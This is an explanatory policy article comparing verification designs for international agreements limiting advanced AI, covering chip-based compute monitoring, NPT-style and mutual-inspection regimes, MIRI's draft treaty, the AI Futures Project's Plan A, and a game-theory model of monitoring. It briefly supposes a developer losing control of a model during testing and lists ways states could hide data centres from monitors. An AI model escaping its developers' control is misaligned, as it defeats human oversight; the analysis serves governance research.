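# Verification design in non-proliferation-style regimes for advanced AI

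## Who is monitored, how closely, and by whom

A non-proliferation-style regime is an international agreement that limits a technology to the few states that already have it and monitors the rest. The regime for nuclear weapons works this way, and some scholars have proposed the same for advanced artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. One proposal drawn from that history is an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, is harder to detect than a reactor, and is developed mostly by private companies.

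As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of advanced AI. Anyone drafting one would have to decide which states to monitor, how closely, and who should do the monitoring. The hardest cases are the states able to develop the most capable AI systems, currently the United States and China.

### Tools, from light to intrusive

Verification is any process by which parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to be very likely to detect a violation, and to do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Weak verification misses some violations, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that it also gives honest states a reason to cheat, since each may want to cheat before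 the others do. This argument assumes that states can see the weakness and don't much trust each other, which seems true at present.

The table lists the main verification tools by how much access they need. Most are among the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe, but declarations come from nuclear practice.

| Tool | What it needs from the state under watch | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
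| Satellite and infrared images | Nothing | Large buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat |
| Customs and financial records | Nothing, if trading partners and banks share theirs | Unusual flows of chips or money |
| Reports from insiders | Nothing, though the state may try to silence them | Hidden sites and projects |
| Energy monitoring | Nothing if spies obtain grid data; consent if outsiders install meters | Roughly how much computing a site does |
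| Declarations | A report by the state itself | Sites and stocks, as a baseline for other checks |
| Location tracking and reporting built into chips | Rules that bind chip makers | Where chips are, and whether someone is using them for a banned purpose |
| Inspection of data centres and chip factories | Entry to the site | Number of chips, size of the facility, signs of tampering |
| Inspection of AI developers | Interviews, training records, possibly code | What a company is training, and how |

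Light monitoring, in the upper part of the table, requires little or no outside access to a state's facilities. Intrusive verification, in the lower part, requires outsiders to have access to buildings, hardware, records or staff. "National technical means" is an older diplomatic term for a state's own tools, such as satellites, for watching others without their consent.

Light monitoring tools have known gaps. A state can build a data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the building beside a power plant so its electricity use does not stand out, or split the work among several small sites. Inspectors could close many of these gaps, but the access they need to confirm that a company is obeying the rules may also reveal how its systems work, which a rival could exploit. This is known as the transparency-security trade-off. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International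 governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think it is most severe where AI overlaps with cyber weapons. A cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows what it is, whereas artillery shells work just as well after someone has counted them.

### The two classes of state in the nuclear treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Under this system, a state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors measure it. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Baker counts five other states that belong to no nuclear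 non-proliferation treaty. Earlier safeguards repeatedly missed facilities that states had not declared, which matters for any plan to copy them.

### Four ways to allocate monitoring

Instead of dividing its members as the NPT does, an agreement can apply the same rules to all of them, as the bans on nuclear testing do. A network of about 300 stations records the acoustic waves and airborne particles that a nuclear test gives off, whoever carries it out. For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an equivalent in which monitors supervise development in all countries. They call it "technology caps" if states enforce it and "International Verification" if an international body does. They object that they know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

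Under a two-class design, a small group of leading states keeps the technology, and all other states forgo it and accept inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this design NPT+ when it is combined with norms on how the leading states may use the technology, and they consider it the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. The design spares leading states the inspections they are most likely to refuse. But it also writes a division between haves and have-nots into law, which Hatz notes has been a complaint about the nuclear regime too, and the states that would have to give up the option of developing the technology have the least to gain from the arrangement.

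Leading states can instead monitor each other, as Washington and Moscow did for decades. Under some of their treaties, each side only watched the other's missiles from a distance, while under others they exchanged lists of the number, type and location of their weapons and sent inspectors to check them. Baker imagines an AI version in which a few leading countries agree that any high-risk training run on their territory needs advance approval from an independent auditor. Such a pact leaves out the rest of the world, so it holds only while outsiders are cautious, far behind, deterred, or cut off from what they need. It may therefore need some non-proliferation policy alongside it.

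In the remaining pattern, suppliers impose monitoring on their customers. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks buyers of American defence equipment before it grants a licence, before the goods ship and again after they arrive. AI chips may come under similar monitoring. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among US policymakers in methods of locating chips, because smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of them. Strictly speaking, this is monitoring without verification, since the buyer's government may not have agreed to anything. Suppliers can therefore set it up quickly, but buyers do not monitor them in return, and the arrangement lasts only as long as buyers have no other supplier.

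These patterns can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles while both belonged to the NPT and restricted their exports.

### Why the proposals count chips

Building an AI system takes algorithms, data and compute (the specialised chips used to train and run the system, and the calculations done on them). Most monitoring proposals focus on compute, for reasons that Emery-Xu and colleagues give. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal. Many people around the world can write the algorithms, and a US law against publishing software could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Chips are physical objects, and a frontier training run needs a great many of them; in 2024 such a run cost roughly $100 million. Training also takes far more compute than running the finished system, so there are fewer builders to monitor than users.

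The supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Much of the literature therefore treats chips as the counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear control, a scarce material that inspectors can count. The comparison would weaken if China built a full supply chain of its own, which it has yet to do. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026.

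Rules about compute usually set a threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The strongest systems of 2024 had used about 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement might ban training runs above a threshold or require a licence for them, and monitors could then estimate a run's FLOP from what they can observe. The number and type of chips in a building determine its maximum computing speed, and its electricity use roughly indicates how hard the chips are working. Multiplying the estimated speed by the length of the run gives the FLOP. Wasil and colleagues caution that estimates from energy alone may reveal only large violations.

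Inspectors use training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy for what a model can do, but the link between the two weakens every year. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three annually. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take about 10²⁴ in two years, and a treaty with a threshold still set at 10²⁵ would miss it. As evidence of this trend, Stanford HAI reports that an open model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to pruning and more careful selection of data. The comparison shows how poorly size can predict performance, but it does not show a 90-fold saving in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. It also covers only several benchmarks,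 not all abilities.

Baker's remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which keeps dangerous systems within the rules. But he says little about a drawback: each reduction brings in smaller facilities, which are more numerous and harder to see from orbit. A regime that began with light monitoring of a few giant sites would therefore need more access to more sites over time.

### How much compute a two-class regime would inspect

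The distribution of chips shows what is at stake in the choice between the four patterns. On October 27, 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on customs records: since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves

100% − 72% − 10% = 18%

for all other countries together. If inspectors visited only non-leading states, they would see less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

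Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a common unit. The last column of the table applies Epoch's shares to that total, and is approximate because the shares and the total come from separate counts.

| Pattern | Whose compute comes under monitoring | Share of world total | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for all | Everyone's | 100% | 17.1 |
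| Mutual inspection between leaders | The United States' and China's | 82% | 14.0 |
| US monitoring of its chip buyers | Everyone's outside the United States | at most 28% | at most 4.8 |
| Two classes of state | Everyone's except the leaders' | 18% | 3.1 |

The third row is a ceiling because China's home-made chips and smuggled ones escape a supplier's checks.

The 18% share for countries other than the United States and China is higher than in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which for May 2025 gave the United States about three quarters and China 15%, leaving only a tenth for everyone else. The data behind that earlier estimate covered just 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so the newer figure deserves more weight. But the share left for other countries may be shrinking. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese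 news report on the October estimate, gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%, leaving 22% for China and all other countries. The same report puts China at 18% of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips. A treaty that counted chips would therefore assign China a larger share than one that measured computing power.

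Smuggling makes it even harder to know where compute is, because some that trade records place in a third country may be running in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but that compute need not be in the United States. The Emirati company G42 plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with several US firms. A two-class agreement would have to specify whether such a site counts as Emirati, and therefore open to inspectors, or as American, and therefore exempt.

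The small share of compute outside the two leading states would still need inspecting if the aim is to stop further countries or groups from building what the leaders had in 2024. Epoch AI lists an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, a plausible figure for a large training run, 10,000 of them perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Ten thousand chips are a third of one percent of the compute outside the two leading states.

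If the aim is also to restrain the leading states, a two-class regime leaves four fifths of the relevant hardware uninspected. The choice of design then depends on what monitoring those states will accept and whether a regime can work if it monitors them only lightly. On the first question, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the answer unknown and observe that IAEA-style inspection has applied largely to regional powers. Against that, Baker can point to two superpowers that told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. On the second, satellites can find SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee or Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but they cannot show what is being trained at either site.

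## Proposed designs for AI and whom each would inspect

The main proposals differ most in how they treat the United States and China. Under NPT+, monitors would watch other states and largely leave these two alone. Under verifiable limits, both would accept the same caps as everyone else and prove that they keep to them. Under an international monopoly, both would hand the most advanced work to a shared institution. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an outcome they consider "perhaps not unlikely", in which one state or company gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms without any agreement.

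### Why NPT+ spares the leaders

NPT+ combines a non-proliferation agreement that confines the technology to a few states, norms for how those states use it, and compensation for the states that forgo it. For AI, the compensation could include access to the leading states' models over the internet. A ministry in Nairobi could then query a model in Virginia without anyone in Kenya holding a copy.

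Tracking goods between states intrudes less than watching activity inside them, because customs officials can follow a shipment of chips across a border without learning what any laboratory does with them. When few states are in the club, intelligence services also have fewer targets, and there are fewer suspects when someone discovers a violation. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that leaders might need to disclose little more to each other than their military doctrines, which a state can reveal without weakening its arsenal.

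Leaders are also more likely to support such a regime because it preserves their position. They tend to fear limits on their own power, since a rival might cheat or gain control of the institution in charge. They worry less about a latecomer cheating, just as a tenth nuclear power would upset the military balance much less than the first did.

The point about latecomers applies to rivalry between states, but less well to misuse. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software rated as far more toxic. A group with a tool like that could kill many people without altering the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if AI leads to weapons against which there is no defence, it is probably imperative to keep them in few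 hands. NPT+ would be most necessary in that case, but even one leak could be disastrous, and the regime's light monitoring of outsiders might miss it.

NPT+ would also need constant upkeep. Leading states and their companies want customers, and governments tend to overlook violations by their friends. The pressure to relax the rules grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a strict Western committee on export controls. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the nuclear regime's success to the priority major powers gave it, with security guarantees for states that complied and threats against those that did not.

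Denying chips to other states can also backfire, because a state with some computing power, but less than its rivals, may skip safety work to keep up. And few countries will tolerate restrictions on chips for advanced AI if ordinary industry needs the same ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say NPT+ is enough only if the incentive to take risks falls as AI improves, and they do not claim to know whether it will. The incentive did fall with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, another warhead added little, and they could agree to reduce their arsenals. The equivalent for AI would be learning to build systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Developers might then see little reason to try something riskier for a modest gain in ability. But if a little more risk always brings a useful advantage, the leading states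 will keep taking it, and limiting the number of such states will only postpone an accident.

### If the danger starts with the leaders

The main objection to NPT+ is that the states it would monitor least are also the most likely to build a dangerous system first. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that many of AI's most severe dangers arise in development. For example, a company could lose control of a model while testing it, before any other country had a copy.

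The objection is stronger the further ahead the leaders are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough 2025 figures imply that the leaders would reach any dangerous level of ability well before a state that NPT+ inspects, so its inspections would not prevent the first dangerous system.

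In defense of NPT+, limiting the number of developers also limits the number of accidents, though the two largest developers would remain. The club's norms might help more if they covered how members train their systems as well as how they use them. But members would then want to check each other's training runs, which they could not do by reading statements of military doctrine. Meeting the objection would therefore require some of the intrusive verification that NPT+ was meant to avoid.

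The objection is weaker when the danger comes from too many people having the technology, since NPT+ exists to prevent its spread. But the leaders are themselves a likely source of that spread. DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States have both released models that anyone can download. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone, and an AI version could forbid leaders to publish the weights of their strongest models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all someone needs to run it). Light monitoring would catch a company that broke this rule, because nobody can publish a model in secret, but it would probably miss a theft or a quiet transfer to an ally.

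### Verifiable limits and their five tests

Verifiable limits would cap what the leaders themselves may build. States enforce technology caps, and an outside monitor can only report violations. Under International Verification, the international body has some control over development itself. For example, no large training run can start without its permission.

Emery-Xu and colleagues list five things that designers of such a regime must work out:

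- **Time to discovery:** how long cheating could continue before anyone noticed.
- **Time to breakout:** how long a cheat would need to reach the forbidden capability.
- **Ability to disrupt:** whether other states could stop the project in time, by force if necessary.
- **Position after collapse:** whether major powers would be worse off than before if the regime failed.
- **Path from the present:** how states would get from today's situation to the proposed one.

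The response window, or the time other states have to react, is the time to breakout minus the time to discovery. Suppose a forbidden system takes 90 days to train and inspectors take 30 days to notice. Other states then have 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out. If better algorithms cut the training time to 30 days, the window falls to zero, even though inspectors notice as quickly as before.

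Simple rules help inspectors discover violations sooner. Inspectors can recognise a data centre above a certain size more easily than they can tell a permitted use of chips from a forbidden one. But simple rules also restrict harmless work.

A state with a large lead has the most to lose from a cap and may also overestimate how long its lead will last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, though Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would. Caps may therefore be easiest to agree before any country is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that caps would let slower competitors catch up. If the regime then collapsed, several rivals might be close to the same breakthrough, each tempted to cut corners on safety. Without caps, one of them might have pulled far enough ahead to feel less pressure to do so. This argument assumes that the winner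 of such a race would be careful, which supporters of caps doubt.

### The 1946 case for a monopoly

In 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government on the international control of atomic energy. Its members unanimously agreed that a system relying on inspection and "similar police-like methods" offered "no prospect of security". Besides their technical objections, they thought that earlier plans had given too little attention to national rivalry, and that trying to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of nuclear science would cause disputes that would doom the regime. They proposed instead that an international body control all uranium and thorium, starting with the mines.

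Inspection is simpler when an international body owns the facilities. If only that body may run a certain kind of plant, an inspector who finds one in national hands doesn't have to determine its purpose. The same would apply to AI if one institution did all the most advanced development and controlled the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would look for large unauthorised collections of chips and would not need to examine what each state was training. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than caps do. If the institution's lead were large enough, it might also discourage rivals from competing.

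Light monitoring would not be enough here either if even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because the monopoly would then have to watch much more than the largest sites. Leaders would also have to give up national control of the most advanced AI, a far greater concession than any other design requires. A state or group of states might take control of the institution and use it against everyone else. To guard against this, major powers could each hold a separate key, with every key needed to start a training run. The data centres could also be put where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

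Guerreschi heads a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants the United States and China to lead a global AI treaty. The proposed treaty is inspired by the Baruch Plan, a failed proposal for atomic energy that Truman's government took to the United Nations in 1946.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft of verifiable limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. They believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe (by which they mean AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), and their agreement would halt progress towards it until someone does, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. The limits on training and hardware are strict:

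| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report including all code and data; written approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |
| Cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | No routine monitoring |
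| Larger cluster | Declaration and continuous monitoring |

Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. States could keep using them, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

The limits on clusters and training runs fit together. At the lower numerical precision that developers often use to save time, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves half of that, 16 chips perform

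16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶

operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs, but would need a lot of patience to do a forbidden one.

Better algorithms would erode this margin, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Leading states may find these clauses the hardest to accept, since they extend monitoring from buildings and hardware to people and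 ideas.

Monitoring at declared sites could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If these could not show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Even this draft therefore gives up some transparency for security, and the states with the largest militaries would probably benefit most from this leniency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others might consider it unfair.

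Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Any party could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft gives both countries all the information the technical body holds and lets them run their own verification. It also allows any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Between the United States and China, these would be attacks by one nuclear power on another, and it is hard to say how credible that threat would be.

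States that refuse to join the agreement would get no foreign inspectors, but parties would normally not sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent chips located in member states, where monitors could see how they used them. The draft encourages intelligence gathering on non-members and permits protective actions against them. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters. The paper acknowledges that such terms are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

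The draft does better on some of the five tests than on others. Large clusters at known sites would be quick to find and easy to disable, but the time to breakout could be short because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, but they rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of AI. They say the political will for the agreement does not exist today, and suggest starting with joint declarations, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. These steps involve little outside access, so light monitoring would be a first stage of the agreement rather than an alternative to it.

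What inspectors would need to check also depends on what the models still in use can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do enough research to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. If some can now do such research, inspectors would have to check what every large cluster is running as well as what it is training, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

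### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the terms in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, without a global regulator. This resembles how Washington and Moscow monitored each other's missiles, but with more participants.

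Plan A's most unusual terms deal with the possibility that the agreement collapses. Each side could have kill switches for data centres that its rival builds after the agreement begins. The rivals could also build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia, for instance, and Chinese ones in Canada. Each could then destroy its rival's new computing power without attacking the rival's homeland. Judged by where each side would stand after a collapse, these terms are more reassuring than MIRI's withdrawal clause, because they do not depend on the departing state's cooperation. But they cover only new chips, so each side would keep the ones it already had, and Mongolia and Canada might object to hosting data centres that could be attacked.

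Both governments would also need to know where the chips are. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan, tracking the chips would make the deal "trustless", meaning neither side could defect even if it wanted to. Critics had called the tracking Orwellian. Few private individuals would notice the rules if they exempted small clusters, as MIRI's do.

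"Trustless" may be too strong a word. According to the interview, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Stanford HAI reported a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 1% would be 171,000, or 17 times the 10,000 chips that could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. These chips would be hard to use together while spread over many small sites, but a government that secretly gathered a tenth of them could still train a model on the scale of 2024's best. The scenario does include a covert Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam, but the project probably fails.

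The MIRI draft would restrict research, while Plan A would make it public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports making research public and gives the reason in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. Others replied that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

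Much of this disagreement is about how far algorithms can improve without large amounts of compute. If most discoveries require large experiments, publishing them is fairly safe, since few outsiders could build on them. But publication would undermine the plan's non-proliferation side if a small team could find a much more efficient method.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedures for making decisions. Somebody has to decide whether a violation occurred, and the penalty may be the destruction of a data centre. Scher and colleagues do set out a procedure, in which a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the matter can go to the Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus, so it could not rule on a dispute between its two founding members, the two leading states, unless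 the accused agreed.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Before co-writing NPT+, Robert Trager worked with a larger group on a scheme for civilian AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. To qualify, a state would have to regulate AI in line with international standards. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose production involved AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips.

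The organisation would mainly examine governments, which would examine their own companies, so foreign inspectors would have less need to enter a laboratory or see its code. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that aviation, shipping and parts of finance already have rules linking market access to common standards. A certification scheme could also start with a few countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began within the G7 and now has 40 members.

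This design could be reached by the most familiar steps, but it covers less than the others. It leaves out military AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that such schemes would not stop a military race. The penalty would also be weakest against the leading states, because most countries could do without AI products from a small exporter but not those from the United States.

The table compares the designs. For NPT+ and the two general models, the details depend on how states wrote the agreement.

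| Design | Who faces inspection | Who inspects | How deeply | What leaders give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | States outside the club | Leading states, suppliers or an agency | Mostly trade in chips | Freedom to share the technology; the cost of compensation |
| Verifiable limits | All states | Other states or an international body | Enough access to detect forbidden training early | Systems above the cap, and some secrecy |
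| International monopoly | All states | The shared institution | Chip supply and large sites | National control of the most advanced AI |
| MIRI draft | All members, with intelligence gathering on the rest | The United States, China and a technical body | Sites, code, data and researchers | Larger training runs, much AI research, and some secrecy |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then other major AI and chip states | The member states themselves | Chips, data centres and published research | Speed, secret research, and sole control of new data centres |
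| Jurisdictional certification | Governments that seek a certificate | An international organisation | National rules and how well regulators enforce them | Freedom to leave civilian AI unregulated |

### What the other states get

When India refused to join the NPT, it complained that the rules turned a temporary lead into a permanent privilege. Any design that reserves the most advanced AI for a few states invites the same complaint. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes the choice that states without frontier AI already face. They can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can steal their data, restrict service, withhold the best models or impose bad terms, or they can limit their use of those systems and become weaker. NPT+ would add a legal barrier for any state that hoped to escape this choice by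 building its own frontier AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that leaders could guarantee everyone else the economic benefits of AI, as the IAEA helps states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy. Formal guarantees might persuade some weaker states to drop out of the race. They also point out that the economics of AI favour large states with or without a treaty. Still, they think NPT+ probably cannot avoid a stratified world, and they suggest that excluded states may need security guarantees as well as money.

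Sharing benefits over the internet answers only part of the complaint. A country that uses a model in an American data centre may gain a great deal from it, but it still depends on a supplier that can cut off access or keep the best version for itself. To change that, the agreement would need terms that a leader could not easily revoke, such as a right to continued service with a penalty for cutting it off. Leaders have a reason to resist such terms, since control over access is part of what they gain from the arrangement.

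Equal limits do not necessarily give states equal power. The MIRI draft applies the same training cap to everyone, but it lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus among its own members. At the start, the United States and China could therefore change the rules for every other member without giving those members a vote. Plan A is more generous in one respect, since it aims to let companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.

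Under the MIRI draft, member states could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and run existing models on them at home, under monitoring. A country that ran a downloadable model this way would not depend on a foreign company to keep the service running, as it would with access over the internet. It could not train a more powerful model than the cap allowed, but neither could the United States or China.

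## Formal models of how much monitoring rivals can accept

An agreement between rivals needs enough monitoring to reassure one side, but not so much that it endangers the other. Game theory can help identify when such a level exists. It assumes that each state does whatever serves it best, given what its rival will do, and counts an agreement as stable only if neither side would gain by breaking it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model of this kind to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an arms race costs both of them money. The paper's explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring that reassures one side can endanger the other. The model shows how this trade-off can rule out a deal that would leave both sides better off.

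### One state that may arm and one that may watch

The model has two states, A and B, which repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. B may arm itself and A may monitor B. For AI, "arming" could mean secretly training a system that the agreement forbids. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share for the period or takes costly action against it, such as war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
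2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides privately whether to invest in arms. One period of investment may or may not produce the weapon.
4. If B invested without success, A may or may not detect it. Detection is more likely if B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new power to demand a larger share.

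Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or takes costly action. B also keeps inspectors out to deny A information that would help A in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix. B is not trying to hide its arming, which A already expects.

Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both states go back to arming or fighting.

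### When A can rely on its own intelligence

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B admits no inspectors and A relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. This is close to light monitoring, although they count voluntary declarations as a form of openness, since a rival may learn more from a declaration than its author intended. A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

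The symbols have these meanings:

- **δ** is how much a state values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **λ** is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapon.
- **τ** is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the surplus, or what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict.
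- **k** is what one period of investment costs B.
- **W** is what B can expect once it has the new weapon.
- **V** is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is its expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of investing in it. The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. A can use the surplus to reward B for complying. B loses that reward if its investment succeeds, because success reveals the investment, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

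Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, W − V = 4 and S = 1. These values are purely illustrative. The temptation is then

−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31

and the expected loss is

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1 = 0.09 + 0.81τ.

For the loss to be at least as large as the temptation, τ must be at least 0.22 / 0.81, or about 27% per period. At that rate, a programme that ran for five periods without success would escape detection about one time in five.

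The detection chance A needs rises steeply with how fast B can arm. If B's chance of success per period doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, A needs a detection chance of about 68%. Coe and Vaynman reach the same conclusion about nuclear weapons, where a state with more expertise needs closer watching because its secret effort would succeed sooner. This is a problem for any plan to watch the leading AI states only lightly. They already have the chips and the researchers, so they could probably break out faster than anyone else.

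The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a hidden bomb changes the balance of power much more when there are no others. Similarly, a cap on AI that left both rivals with powerful systems might need less monitoring than a much stricter one, but only if going slightly over the cap brought little advantage.

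### How inspections can fail at every level of access

If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can let inspectors in. This improves detection, but A may also learn things that would help it in a conflict, such as the locations of targets. A deal with such access, called an open deal, therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to detect cheating. The formula is the same as before, except that τ is now the chance of detection with inspectors present, and S and V may change because A can punish B while B is exposed.

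Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm B than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman write this as

1 + δWᴬ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)Vᶜ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where Wᴬ is what A can expect from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection, and Vᶜ is what B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The right-hand side is the total value the two states have to divide. If A's gain from exploiting what it has learned and B's gain from closing its doors and arming add up to more than that total, no division can satisfy both.

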